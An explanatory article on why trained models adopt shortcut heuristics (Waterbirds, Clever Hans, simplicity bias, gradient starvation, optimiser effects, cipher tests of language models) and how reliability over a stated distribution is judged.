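# The reliability of default heuristics that AI models learn in training

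## What a learned default heuristic is and when it counts as reliable

A learned default heuristic is an inference pattern that training has made a model's first response to a kind of input. It relies on a cue that takes less computation to use than doing the full task. For example, an image classifier might answer "waterbird" whenever a picture contains water, and a language model might judge that two sentences conflict because one contains the word "never". Both heuristics will be right much of the time, or training would not have produced them. How far a person can trust their answers depends on the inputs the model receives in use.

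### Fitting a network to examples

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. An image classifier, for example, takes a grid of pixel values and outputs a label. Training uses examples whose correct labels people already know. The network computes a label for an example, a loss function measures how far that output is from the correct one, and an optimiser shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. This repeats across the examples until the network labels nearly all of them correctly. Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning then adapts it to instructions, ratings or rewards.

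The loss depends on the model's answer, not on how the model reached it. If two properties of a photograph both indicate the label, the model can lower the loss by using either, and it often learns to use the one that is easier to extract.

To study this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a set of pictures called Waterbirds (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). The task is to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land.

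The bird is the core feature, the property that determines the right answer wherever the task is posed. The background is a cue, the property of the input that a heuristic responds to. It indicates the correct label in 95% of the training data, and this percentage is its predictivity. A shortcut is a heuristic whose cue predicts the right answer in the training data but not everywhere the model is used. A distribution is the mix of cases, with their frequencies, that examples are drawn from. A distribution shift occurs when the cases a model is used on differ from the training cases, and the new cases are called out-of-distribution.

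A network can depend on a cue to varying degrees. A standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on these pictures scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background (its worst-group accuracy). A rule based only on the background would have scored zero on that combination, so the network was also using something about the birds. It had to, because it fitted every training picture, including the 56 where the background is misleading. When the researchers stopped training after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the background alone would give.

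For the arithmetic below, some invented numbers are handier. Suppose the background is right in 95 of 100 training photographs and in 60 of 100 photographs from a new site, say a reserve where ducks and gulls rest on a grass bank. (The 60 is unrelated to the measured 60.0%.)

### Shortcuts in networks, rats, students and a horse

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account of how such rules go unnoticed by the people who train a model. It sorts the decision rules open to a network by which tests they pass. Most possible rules fail even on the training data. Some fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same distribution, which is overfitting. The rules that also work on new examples include both the shortcut and the solution the designers intended, and only a test on a different distribution distinguishes them.

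One demonstration used a small network and pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned to tell them apart by location. Shape or the number of white pixels would also have worked in training, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the training data indicated that people wanted the network to use shape.

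The same thing happens outside toy examples. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and it based its predictions largely on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

They concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Whether a rule is a shortcut therefore depends on the task. For a program that has to sort the same pictures by habitat, the background is the core feature and the bird is the shortcut.

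Geirhos and colleagues also compare networks with animals and students. Rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze, despite poor colour vision, turned out to be smelling the paint, according to a personal communication from the early 1990s. In the student example, Bob memorises a chapter on Hannibal and outscores Alice, who understands the history, because the exam asks how many elephants there were. An essay question would favour Alice. The cases share a gap between the score on a test and the ability the test was meant to measure, but the comparisons do not establish a common mechanism.

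A much better documented case gave the phenomenon one of its older names, the Clever Hans effect. Hans was a horse in Berlin whose owner, Mr. von Osten, believed it could read, count and do sums, tapping out its answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes his tests of the horse in *Clever Hans*, published in English in 1911. He alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. When shown a numeral, the horse tapped correctly in 98% of the first kind of trial and 8% of the second. For sums, it was right 29 times out of 31 and 3 times out of 31. Tests with large blinders showed that the horse relied on sight, since 89% of its answers were right when it could see the questioner and 6% when it could not. The cue was a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made unknowingly when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst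 could make the horse fail by suppressing the jerk and get any number he liked by making it deliberately.

An earlier test used smaller blinders, and in 39 of its 108 trials nobody could tell whether the horse had peeked. The horse answered 72% of those trials correctly. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that the horse needed no visual signal.

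### Reliability over a stated distribution

For the audiences Hans usually had, watching the questioner's head was an excellent method. That is why a statement about reliability has to name the cases it covers. The reliability of a heuristic is the probability, over a stated distribution, that the answer is right given that the heuristic produced it. For a heuristic *h* and a distribution *D*:

reliability(*h*, *D*) = P(answer is right | *h* produced the answer), for cases from *D*

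If the network always answers by the background, the reliability of that heuristic is 0.95 on the training distribution and 0.60 at the new site, even though the network hasn't changed. Even a fixed set of pictures gives different figures under different weightings, each correct for a different mix of cases. Sagawa and colleagues split each class of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in their test set, so by a plain count a rule based only on the background would score 50%. For their averages they reweighted the groups to the training proportions, which gives the same rule a score of 95%.

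Naming the groups may not be enough either, because the makeup of a group can change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests this by changing the mix of species within the smallest Waterbirds group while keeping the groups the same. The worst-group accuracy of PDE, an existing training method, dropped by about 34.7%.

The condition in the formula, "given that the heuristic produced it", distinguishes a heuristic's reliability from the whole model's accuracy. *Reliability in Machine Learning* (Grote, Genin and Sullivan) defines accuracy as the probability that the model's label matches the true one for a case from the distribution. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network at the new site classifies 50 of 100 photographs by the background and gets 30 right, and classifies the other 50 by the bird and gets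 48 right. Its accuracy is 78%, but the reliability of the background heuristic is 60%, so someone who knew only the accuracy would put too much trust in the 50 answers based on the background.

Grote and colleagues also explain what the usual test can guarantee. Developers hold back part of their data, choose a model using the rest, and score it once on the part they held back. If the held-back examples played no part in the choice, the score is an unbiased estimate of accuracy on future cases from the same distribution, but there is no guarantee for cases from any other distribution.

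Reliance is a different quantity again: how far a model's answer depends on a given cue. A model may or may not use a cue, and the cue may or may not be sound for the cases at hand, which gives four combinations. (Where the model does not use the cue, "sound" means that it would have given the right answer.)

| | Background sound (right in 95 of 100) | Background unsound (right in 60 of 100) |
|---|---|---|
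| **Used** | The network goes by the background on photographs like those it trained on, and is mostly right. | The same network at the new site gets 40 of 100 wrong. |
| **Unused** | The network goes by the bird. The background would have served nearly as well. | The network goes by the bird, and the misleading background does no harm. |

A high score on familiar photographs doesn't show which of the two left cells a network is in. The difference matters because a network in the top left cell moves to the top right one as soon as the photographs change. Researchers have to measure reliance and soundness separately. They measure reliance by changing the background and checking whether the network's answer changes, and soundness by going to the site and counting how often the background matches the bird.

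### How wide the range should be

A version of this problem arises in process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Beddor (2026) writes in *Reliabilism and its Rivals* that, on the most common reading, a process is reliable if it yields a high ratio of true to false beliefs in some relevant domain of situations. Philosophers disagree about how to define that domain. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) draws on AI systems to argue that it must be much narrower than all possible uses of the process.

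Buijsman's argument starts with a person who cannot see a picture and believes what a classifier outputs about it. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time in testing. But nearly every classifier is unreliable over all possible inputs, because a large share of possible pixel grids are nonsense, such as static, and the classifier usually cannot answer "none of these". Classifiers can also fail on realistic pictures. Buijsman cites a vision model that recognised vehicles perfectly in their typical positions but misclassified 97% of their possible poses. Systems can also become unreliable over time, as when the pandemic changed what people bought and demand forecasts failed. So if reliability had to hold over every possible input, nobody could be justified in believing an AI system's output. Buijsman thinks people clearly can be, and concludes that reliability must be judged over a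 local range of inputs.

A sceptic could accept all these facts and still reject the word "plainly", but that premise matters little to someone deciding whether to use a model. A warden who sorts photographs from one reserve needs to know the error rate on that reserve's photographs, and a failure on overturned buses does not change that rate.

The more serious worry is that a narrow enough range makes anything reliable. Among positive whole numbers, someone who multiplies by adding is right only for 2 × 2, but never fails if the range contains only that problem. Conee and Feldman (1998) raise a related difficulty in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. A person who sees a maple through a window is using a visual process, a tree-identifying process, a daytime process and many others, each with its own reliability. They argue that picking the description after seeing which beliefs turned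 out well explains no more than saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins races. Restricting the range in Waterbirds to pictures whose background matches the bird would be the same mistake, since the background heuristic is always right on those pictures.

Buijsman restricts which range of cases counts. The range must be reasonably large, and it must be chosen without looking at where the process succeeds. Its cases must resemble the actual one in content and in input, allowing for plausible changes to the input. For the answer "hammer", the cases are the pictures the system labels as hammers and the pictures that really contain one, so misses count too. The success must also not be an accident, though Buijsman leaves a full account of "accident" to future work.

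Under the independence requirement, a range is usable if a person can tell whether a case falls inside it before knowing the right answer. "Pictures from the old site, taken in summer" passes this test. The requirement rules out the Waterbirds trick because nobody can pick out the pictures whose background matches the bird without already knowing the bird.

Similarity is harder to define. One of Buijsman's examples is a young bird that recognises its parent by a red spot on the beak. He would leave out cases where the spot has another colour, partly because red is exactly what the process uses and partly because such cases are implausible. The first reason alone would also rule out varying the background, so the background heuristic could hardly fail. The second reason avoids this problem, because a duck on grass is plausible. The range therefore has to include the plausible cases in which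 the cue and the core feature do not occur together, and identifying them takes knowledge of the site as much as of the model.

When the range is set this way, a system can be reliable for some inputs and not for others. Buijsman's example is software that classified gender from photographs of faces. It was right about 99% of the time for white men and 65.3% of the time for the group where it did worst. He finds it plausible that a user can be justified in believing its output for white men but not for all faces.

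Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that the success rate required for reliability depends on the moral stakes of the use. The choice of range does not determine this threshold. A rate of 95% may be ample for sorting bird pictures but far too low for a robot that helps police search a suspected bomb laboratory.

### The order of work

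Judging a heuristic requires establishing that the model uses it and how often it is right over a range fixed beforehand. Researchers first use what is known about training to predict which cues a model is likely to have picked up, then search its behaviour for actual candidates. Controlled tests like Pfungst's show whether a candidate cue decides the answer, and examining the inside of the network can show how. Researchers measure reliability across distributions after that, because the error rate of a heuristic the model never uses predicts none of its mistakes. If the heuristic is not reliable enough for the purpose, developers try to correct the model and run the tests again. For cases that no test has reached, the only evidence left may be the heuristic's origin. How much a history of training supports trusting a heuristic, compared with evolution or a childhood, is a separate question.

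## Why training settles on shortcuts

When two properties of an input both indicate the label, a network does not always learn to use the better indicator. Which one it uses depends on the data, the architecture and the optimiser. Researchers understand these factors well enough to roughly predict which indicator a network will use before testing it.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how well it predicts the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use it. The water behind a bird is much more available than the shape of the bird's bill, because the water fills much of the picture and has a distinctive colour, while the bill covers only a few pixels.

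In natural photographs the two properties are hard to vary separately, so Hermann and colleagues generated artificial data. Each example starts as two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the potential shortcut. A feature's predictivity is how often the sign of its number correctly indicates the class. The researchers fixed the core feature's predictivity at 0.9 and kept the shortcut's between 0.5 and 0.9. They then multiplied each number by a random direction to get a list of 100 values, and gave the network only the sum of the two lists.

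To make a feature more available, they multiplied it by a larger factor before the addition. The feature then carries the same information as before but accounts for more of the variation in the input. They also tried passing a feature through several layers of a random network, so a model has to undo those layers to recover it.

Both features carry information about the label, so even an ideal classifier may use the shortcut to some extent. The researchers therefore measured only the excess:

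shortcut bias = reliance of the trained model − reliance of the optimal classifier

Reliance on the shortcut was measured on 900 probe examples spread evenly over the possible pairs of hidden numbers, so that the two features point to different classes on half of them. The score is how closely a classifier's answers follow the shortcut minus how closely they follow the core feature. It ranges from +1 for a classifier that always follows the shortcut to −1 for one that always follows the core feature. A network's shortcut bias is its score minus the optimal classifier's. For example, if the network scored 0.13 and the optimal classifier −0.40, the bias would be 0.53. These two scores are invented, but one of the trained networks did have a bias of 0.53.

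When two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was available enough, they relied on it even though it was less predictive than the core feature. With a shortcut that was right 85% of the time and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, this bias grew as the researchers added layers. The bias was also larger in networks with a nonlinear step between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, than in linear networks.

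The same pattern appeared in images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the class. The network relied on the larger shape even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the class better. On Waterbirds, accuracy on birds against the wrong background fell much faster than it would have for an optimal classifier as they raised the background's predictivity and held the bird's at 0.99. Shrinking the background or removing its colour restored some of that accuracy. Someone checking a training set for likely shortcuts can therefore start with large, vivid cues that correlate with the label, even if they are somewhat less predictive than the core feature.

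### Why nonlinear networks are more exposed

Hermann and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel to explain the difference between linear and ReLU networks. A very wide network trained by gradient descent behaves approximately like a method that predicts a new input's label from the labels of similar training inputs. The kernel measures this similarity, and the network's architecture determines the kernel. Together, the kernel and the data determine a set of basic patterns called eigenfunctions, and the network's prediction is a weighted sum of them.

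A two-layer linear network on their data has only one such pattern, a weighted sum of the two features, so making a feature slightly more available changes the size of the prediction but not its shape. By this measure, the network is equally insensitive to the availability of both features.

The ReLU network's prediction is a mixture of two patterns, one straight and one curved. A change in availability alters their proportions, which changes the prediction's shape. The effect is greater for the feature with the larger product of amplification and class separation (how far apart the two classes lie on that feature, which determines its predictivity). When both features are equally predictive, the more available one always has the larger product, and enough amplification gives the shortcut the larger product even when the core feature is more predictive.

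The proof covers wide two-layer networks, approximates the ReLU kernel with a simpler formula and assumes that examples of a class vary little. The last assumption turns out to matter. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks on data with groups of unequal size and real variation inside each group. If the centres of the groups lie at right angles to each other, the weight that the trained network puts on a group's direction is

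weight = *s* × *d* / (*v* + *s* × *d*²)

where *s* is the group's share of the data, *d* the distance of its centre from the origin and *v* the average variance within groups. Take one group with 47.5% of the data and another with 2.5%, both at distance 1. With a variance of 0.001, the weights are 1.00 and 0.96, so group size hardly matters. With a variance of 0.1, they are 0.83 and 0.20. A linear model can therefore also end up dominated by a shortcut, provided that the examples the shortcut fits are common and the data are as scattered as real data usually are. Choosing a linear model is no safeguard.

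### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to arrive at simple functions. It is often useful, since a simple rule that fits the data is less likely to be a memorised list of examples. It becomes a problem when the simplest rule that fits is a shortcut.

The best-known demonstration comes from Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They joined images from MNIST (handwritten digits) to images from CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Each image in one class combined a 0 with a car, and each image in the other combined a 1 with a truck. Either half is enough to identify the class, but the digits are far easier to tell apart. A linear model classifies the digits with 99.9% accuracy and the vehicles with only about 69%.

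Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy on pictures that combined a digit half and a vehicle half. When the researchers replaced the digit half at random, the networks could no longer separate the classes. Replacing the vehicle half had no effect. GoogLeNet, one of the four, scored 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone, so the vehicles were learnable. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeats the experiment with two models and finds the same result. Accuracy is about 48% with random digits, roughly chance, and 99.9% with random vehicles.

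In that dataset the digits are as predictive as the vehicles, so a network can ignore the vehicles, which are harder to learn, without losing accuracy on familiar pictures. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that shortcuts do reduce accuracy on some real tasks, using tissue scans, textiles, ground surfaces and other images in which fine texture matters more than shape. Any image can be split into low frequencies, such as gradual shading, and high frequencies, such as the weave of a cloth. The networks based most of their decisions on a few of the lowest frequencies. When the researchers removed these from the training and test images, accuracy rose by up to 10% on new images of the same kind and by up to 40% on images with added fog. The higher frequencies were the better guide, but standard training had made too little use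 of them. A shortcut can therefore lower accuracy on the ordinary test as well, though nobody would notice without a second model to compare.

### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is a mechanism that helps produce simplicity bias during training. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to any feature that a network learns faster than the others.

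The mechanism follows from the usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy. Under this loss, an example's pull on the parameters is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Suppose 95 of 100 training photographs show a bird on its usual background and five do not. With invented probabilities, training goes like this:

1. At the start *p* is 0.5 for every photograph, so each pulls with a strength of 0.5. The 95 ordinary photographs together pull with 47.5, and this signal strengthens the use of both the background and the bird.
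2. The background is more available, so the network's use of it grows faster. Soon *p* is 0.99 on the 95 ordinary photographs.
3. Each of them now pulls with 0.01, and all 95 together with 0.95. They still contain everything needed to learn the shape of a bird, but the signal for learning it is a fiftieth of what it was.
4. On the five exceptions the background gives the wrong answer, so *p* is about 0.01 and each pulls with 0.99. Together they pull with 4.95, more than all the others.

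The network can reduce the loss on the five exceptions by learning what distinguishes the birds, or by memorising some accidental detail of each picture. Memorising is often easy with so few pictures. According to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), the loss in shortcut learning usually flattens on the majority, and the model then overfits to the minority. This matches the results on Waterbirds, where accuracy on the worst group improved late in training but stayed far below the average.

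If there are no exceptions at all, step 4 never happens. The digit-and-vehicle pictures had no exceptions, which explains why the networks ignored the vehicles so completely. Pezeshki and colleagues show that a small change to the data can be enough to cause this. They trained a small ReLU network to separate two classes of points on a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer did not make it use the vertical coordinate, and neither did several standard regularisers or a different optimiser.

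### Whether the harder feature is missing or only unused

Despite starvation, a network often seems to represent the harder feature. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits with one extra bright pixel, whose position also identified the digit. They then made test images in which the pixel indicated a different digit from the handwriting, and fitted a linear probe to the network's last hidden layer. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's internal values as input, and its accuracy indicates what information those values contain. Throughout training, the probe could recover both the digit and the pixel perfectly. Where a network's answers shifted towards the pixel, the pixel's influence had grown, but the layer still contained the information about the handwritten digit.

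The evidence is weaker for the harder case of pictures that each contain a digit and a vehicle. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained a series of networks on these pictures, preventing each from using the internal directions that its predecessors had used most. The early networks still relied entirely on the digits. Swapping the digits made nearly every answer wrong, while swapping the vehicles changed nothing. Yet a probe on the middle layers of five early networks could tell cars from trucks with 65% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The probe's accuracy was 69% on late networks, which had come to use the vehicles.

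Yunis warns that these percentages are probably too high, because the probe was almost as large as the original model. The 65% figure also does not show that the early networks had learned to recognise vehicles. A linear model working directly on the vehicle pixels is right about 69% of the time, so the 65% may reflect only pixel information that the network preserved.

How much of the core feature survives also seems to depend on the layer. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on skewed and clean data and finds that early layers mostly add the spurious feature, while later layers mostly lose the core one. It advises against a single layer-by-layer remedy because this balance varied between datasets and architectures. For prediction, the safe conclusion is that starvation limits a network's use of a feature more reliably than it limits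 the feature's presence.

### How the outcome changes with the amount of data

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for calculating when a network will switch from one rule to another. The method is based on the minimum description length principle, under which the best model of a dataset is the one that allows the shortest complete description of the data.

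Imagine a sender who has to transmit the labels of *N* pictures to someone who already has the pictures. The sender first transmits a rule for predicting labels, and then whatever extra information is needed to get every label exactly right. A crude rule is short but needs many corrections. A precise rule takes longer to state and needs few. Some of the correction cost is noise that no rule could predict, and since this part is the same for every rule, it drops out of the comparison. What remains is

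cost of a rule = bits to describe the rule + *N* × excess bits per example

where the excess is measured against the best possible predictor. Marty and colleagues propose that training leads to the rule with the lowest cost. The first term is fixed and the second grows with the data, so the cheapest rule can change as *N* grows.

Suppose there are three rules for classifying photographs of birds from several reserves, with invented figures. The spurious rule uses the background. It takes 1,000 bits to describe and has an excess of 0.30 bits per example. The robust rule uses the bird. It takes 10,000 bits to describe and has an excess of 0.05 bits per example, because some birds are blurred or half hidden. The third rule uses the bird but also identifies the reserve from details of the scenery and applies what is typical of that reserve. It takes 50,000 bits to describe and has no excess.

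| Number of examples | Spurious rule | Robust rule | Rule that also reads the environment | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 10,500 | 50,000 | Spurious |
| 36,000 | 11,800 | 11,800 | 50,000 | Spurious and robust tie |
| 100,000 | 31,000 | 15,000 | 50,000 | Robust |
| 800,000 | 241,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | Robust and environment tie |
| 2,000,000 | 601,000 | 110,000 | 50,000 | Environment |

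Two rules have the same total when the longer description of one is exactly offset by its smaller accumulated excess. For the first change, 1,000 + 0.30*N* = 10,000 + 0.05*N*, which gives *N* = 9,000 / 0.25 = 36,000. For the second, 10,000 + 0.05*N* = 50,000, which gives *N* = 40,000 / 0.05 = 800,000. Between these sizes, the robust rule has the lowest total.

More data therefore removes simple shortcuts first and may later introduce complicated ones. The rule based on the environment performs best of the three on photographs from the reserves in the training set, so no test on those reserves would reveal its weakness. At a new reserve, the cues it depends on are missing. The pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise hospitals used this kind of cue.

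There can also be no range of *N* in which training favors the robust rule. If the background were a better guide, with an excess of 0.06, the robust rule would not overtake it until *N* = 9,000 / 0.01 = 900,000. By then, training would already favor the third rule over both. Collecting more photographs from the same reserves would therefore move the network straight from a simple shortcut to a complex one. Photographs from more varied reserves would help because they make the background a worse guide, so the robust rule overtakes it at a smaller *N*.

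### Testing the compression account

Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on the task of telling whether a coloured handwritten digit was below 5. The images came from two artificial environments. In one, low digits were green and high digits were red, and in the other the colours were reversed.

The first experiment tested whether networks would learn the simple shortcut, the digit's colour, or the robust rule, its shape. Three quarters of the images came from one environment, so colour gave the right label 75% of the time, while shape always did. Networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more.

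In the second experiment, the environments were equally common, which made colour useless by itself. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels, so predictions based on the digit's shape could be at most 85% accurate. A watermark, a pattern of pixels in the last column, identified the environment, and together with the colour it determined the label exactly. To use it, a network had to memorise 50 patterns for each environment. The networks relied most on shape at intermediate amounts of data. With more data, they switched from shape to the watermark, although only shape would still have worked in a new environment.

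The researchers measured reliance on each feature by shuffling it across the test images and recording how far accuracy fell. They repeated this with different levels of noise and numbers of watermarks. Networks switched from colour to watermarks sooner when the colours were noisier, and later when the set of watermarks was larger. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

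The agreement is close, but the prediction depends on the networks more than it may seem. Nobody can determine a rule's description length from the data alone. Marty and colleagues estimated it by training the same kind of network on images where only one feature was informative and adding up its excess errors until it had learned that feature. A "simple" rule is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The account uses how fast a network learns each feature separately to predict which it will use when they occur together. This is useful because a developer who can isolate the candidate cues could make the same measurements before training the full model.

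The experiments used small networks. The calculation assumes that each rule uses separate features, but the networks switched between rules gradually, using a mixture near the predicted points. Photographs usually contain many partly predictive cues, which would make the switch even more gradual. A model that has already learned to represent birds in pretraining needs fewer additional bits for the robust rule, so it should reach that rule with less data.

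### The effect of the optimiser

Optimisers differ in how they turn gradients into parameter updates, and this affects which features grow first. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient. Adam, for years the usual choice, rescales the step for each parameter separately. Muon, a newer method that DeepSeek used for its V4 model, treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and makes the update equally strong in all the directions in the gradient.

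Dragutinović and colleagues explain the consequences with a two-layer linear network, where theory gives exact learning times. Gradient descent learns features one after another, strongest first, taking time proportional to 1/*s* for a feature of strength *s*. A simplified version of Muon learns all features at the same rate, so it completes each in time proportional to √*s*. If two features have strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weak one as the strong one, while simplified Muon takes half as long.

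Some experiments suggest that training with SGD makes networks rely on shortcuts more than training with Adam does. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained small networks to separate handwritten zeros from ones and twos. Images in one class had a red patch in the corner, and images in the other had a green patch. When the colours were swapped at test time, the network trained with SGD was right 66.6% of the time and the one trained with Adam was right 86% of the time.

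Dragutinović and colleagues found that the ranking of optimizers depends on the strength of the spurious feature. They added a pixel to images of digits, varied its brightness, and measured each network's best accuracy on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the stronger feature. SGD learned the digit long before the pixel, while Muon learned both together, and SGD did better. When the pixel was bright, SGD learned the pixel first and Muon did better. Adam could also do worse than SGD. SGD still did better with a faint pixel and Muon with a bright one when only 95% or 90% of the training images contained the pixel.

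These were the best scores reached during training, and a developer can tell when to stop to get them only by using test images that lack the shortcut. But at the standard brightness, the difference was still there after 100 passes through the data. When the pixel and the handwriting disagreed, the network trained with SGD more often followed the handwriting, while the one trained with Muon more often followed the pixel.

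Other results are just as mixed. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports that feature quality differs systematically between Muon, Adam and SGD when architecture and training budget are the same, with Muon ahead of Adam. Yunis found that a network trained with Muon did not use the vehicles in the digit-and-vehicle pictures. The digits and vehicles differ in how much computation they require as well as in strength, and equalising the updates did not make up for that.

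The experiments by Dragutinović and colleagues each ran in minutes on a single graphics processor, so they are weak evidence about the size of the effect in large models. They do rule out recommending one optimiser as a general defence against shortcuts. To predict the effect of changing the optimiser, a developer first has to estimate whether the cue or the core feature is stronger in the data. That is easy when the cue is a pixel of known brightness, but much harder when it is the scenery in a collection of photographs.

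## Which stage of training a language model's default comes from

A language model's default can come from pretraining or from either of two kinds of fine-tuning, instruction tuning and reward training. Instruction tuning teaches the model to imitate written examples of good answers. In reward training, the model generates its own answers and an optimiser strengthens whatever led to high scores. Someone who knows which stage produced a default can reasonably guess where else it will appear, including in untested models and tasks.

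| Origin | Comparison that isolates it | Where else to expect the default |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction | Same pretrained model, different fine-tuning | Other products built on that pretrained model, and tasks where the right answer is unusual as text |
| Instruction data | Same data, different pretrained models | Other models fine-tuned on that data |
| Reward | Same model before and after reward training | Models trained on similar ratings, and tasks where raters would like the same thing |

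### Text prediction and the pull of likely answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that to predict a system's strengths and weaknesses, we should ask what problem shaped it. They borrow this approach from biology, where Clark's nutcrackers, which store thousands of seeds a year, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored food. For a language model, the problem is predicting the next word of Internet text. McCoy and colleagues therefore predict that a model should do better on tasks that are common in text than on equally difficult rare ones, better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, and, to a lesser degree, better when the input is probable.

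The argument for the second prediction uses Bayes' rule. A system that looks for the most probable output given an input is in effect maximising

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the input, and the second measures how probable the candidate is as text in general. In a task with only one right answer, such as decoding a cipher, the second factor should not matter, because the first factor is zero for every wrong candidate. But a network's estimates are rarely exactly zero, so the second factor still has some influence on the answer.

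In one test by McCoy and colleagues, a sentence in code contained the made-up name "Annathon", which GPT-4 decoded as "Annabeth". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "Annathon" a fit of 0.90 and "Annabeth" a fit of 0.05, but that "Annabeth" is 30 times as probable as text. Multiplying fit by relative probability gives 0.90 for "Annathon" and 1.50 for "Annabeth", so the model chooses the wrong name. If the model were better at the cipher and gave "Annabeth" a fit of 0.01, the products would be 0.90 and 0.30, and it would choose the right one. This formula describes the problem that a model is trained to solve, and a model that solves it well should behave roughly as if it did the multiplication, though McCoy and colleagues do not assume that it actually does.

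The code was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, called rot-13, "a" becomes "n". People use rot-13 in online forums to hide puzzle solutions, and it is about 60 times as common in Internet text as rot-2. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) explain in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* that shift ciphers make a good test because researchers can vary difficulty and frequency separately. The size of the shift determines how many steps decoding takes, while a cipher's popularity depends on forum habits and on tutorials, which favour shifts of 1 and 3. Researchers can also make the hidden message as probable or improbable as they want.

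McCoy and colleagues used 100 sentences from a news site as high-probability messages. They made medium-probability versions by swapping in unlikely words of the same length, then shuffled the words in those versions to make low-probability ones. On rot-13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the high-probability messages correctly and 13% of the low-probability ones. It also did much better on rot-13 than on rot-2. Its mistakes tended to be fluent. Given the rot-12 version of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

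Other tasks showed the same pattern. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it was not. It encoded messages in rot-13 correctly 21% of the time when the input was probable and 11% of the time when it was improbable. Input probability did not significantly affect GPT-3.5's accuracy on the encoding task, which is consistent with the prediction that input probability matters less than output probability.

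These figures are from 2023, and the researchers mostly asked for an answer with no intermediate steps. They claimed that some cases are harder for a language model than others, which is compatible with a model learning to do all of them. *Embers of Autoregression* also doesn't fully trace the errors to one stage of training. Both models had gone through instruction tuning, but McCoy and colleagues left that stage out of their analysis because they conjectured that the much longer pretraining stage matters more. The evidence for pretraining as the source is that the errors occur where the theory predicts.

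GPT-4o, a later model, could write programs that solved ciphers, but it sometimes failed when it worked out the answers in text, especially if the decoded message wasn't English. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), all the programs it wrote for the task ran and gave correct outputs. In text, it decoded every real-word message at a shift of 3, but only 28% of messages made of random letters. At a shift of 9, it decoded 68% of the real-word messages and 32% of the random ones.

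### Reasoning models on the same test

Reasoning models get further training, usually by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in text before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the test on OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. Output probability therefore still affected accuracy after training aimed at this kind of task.

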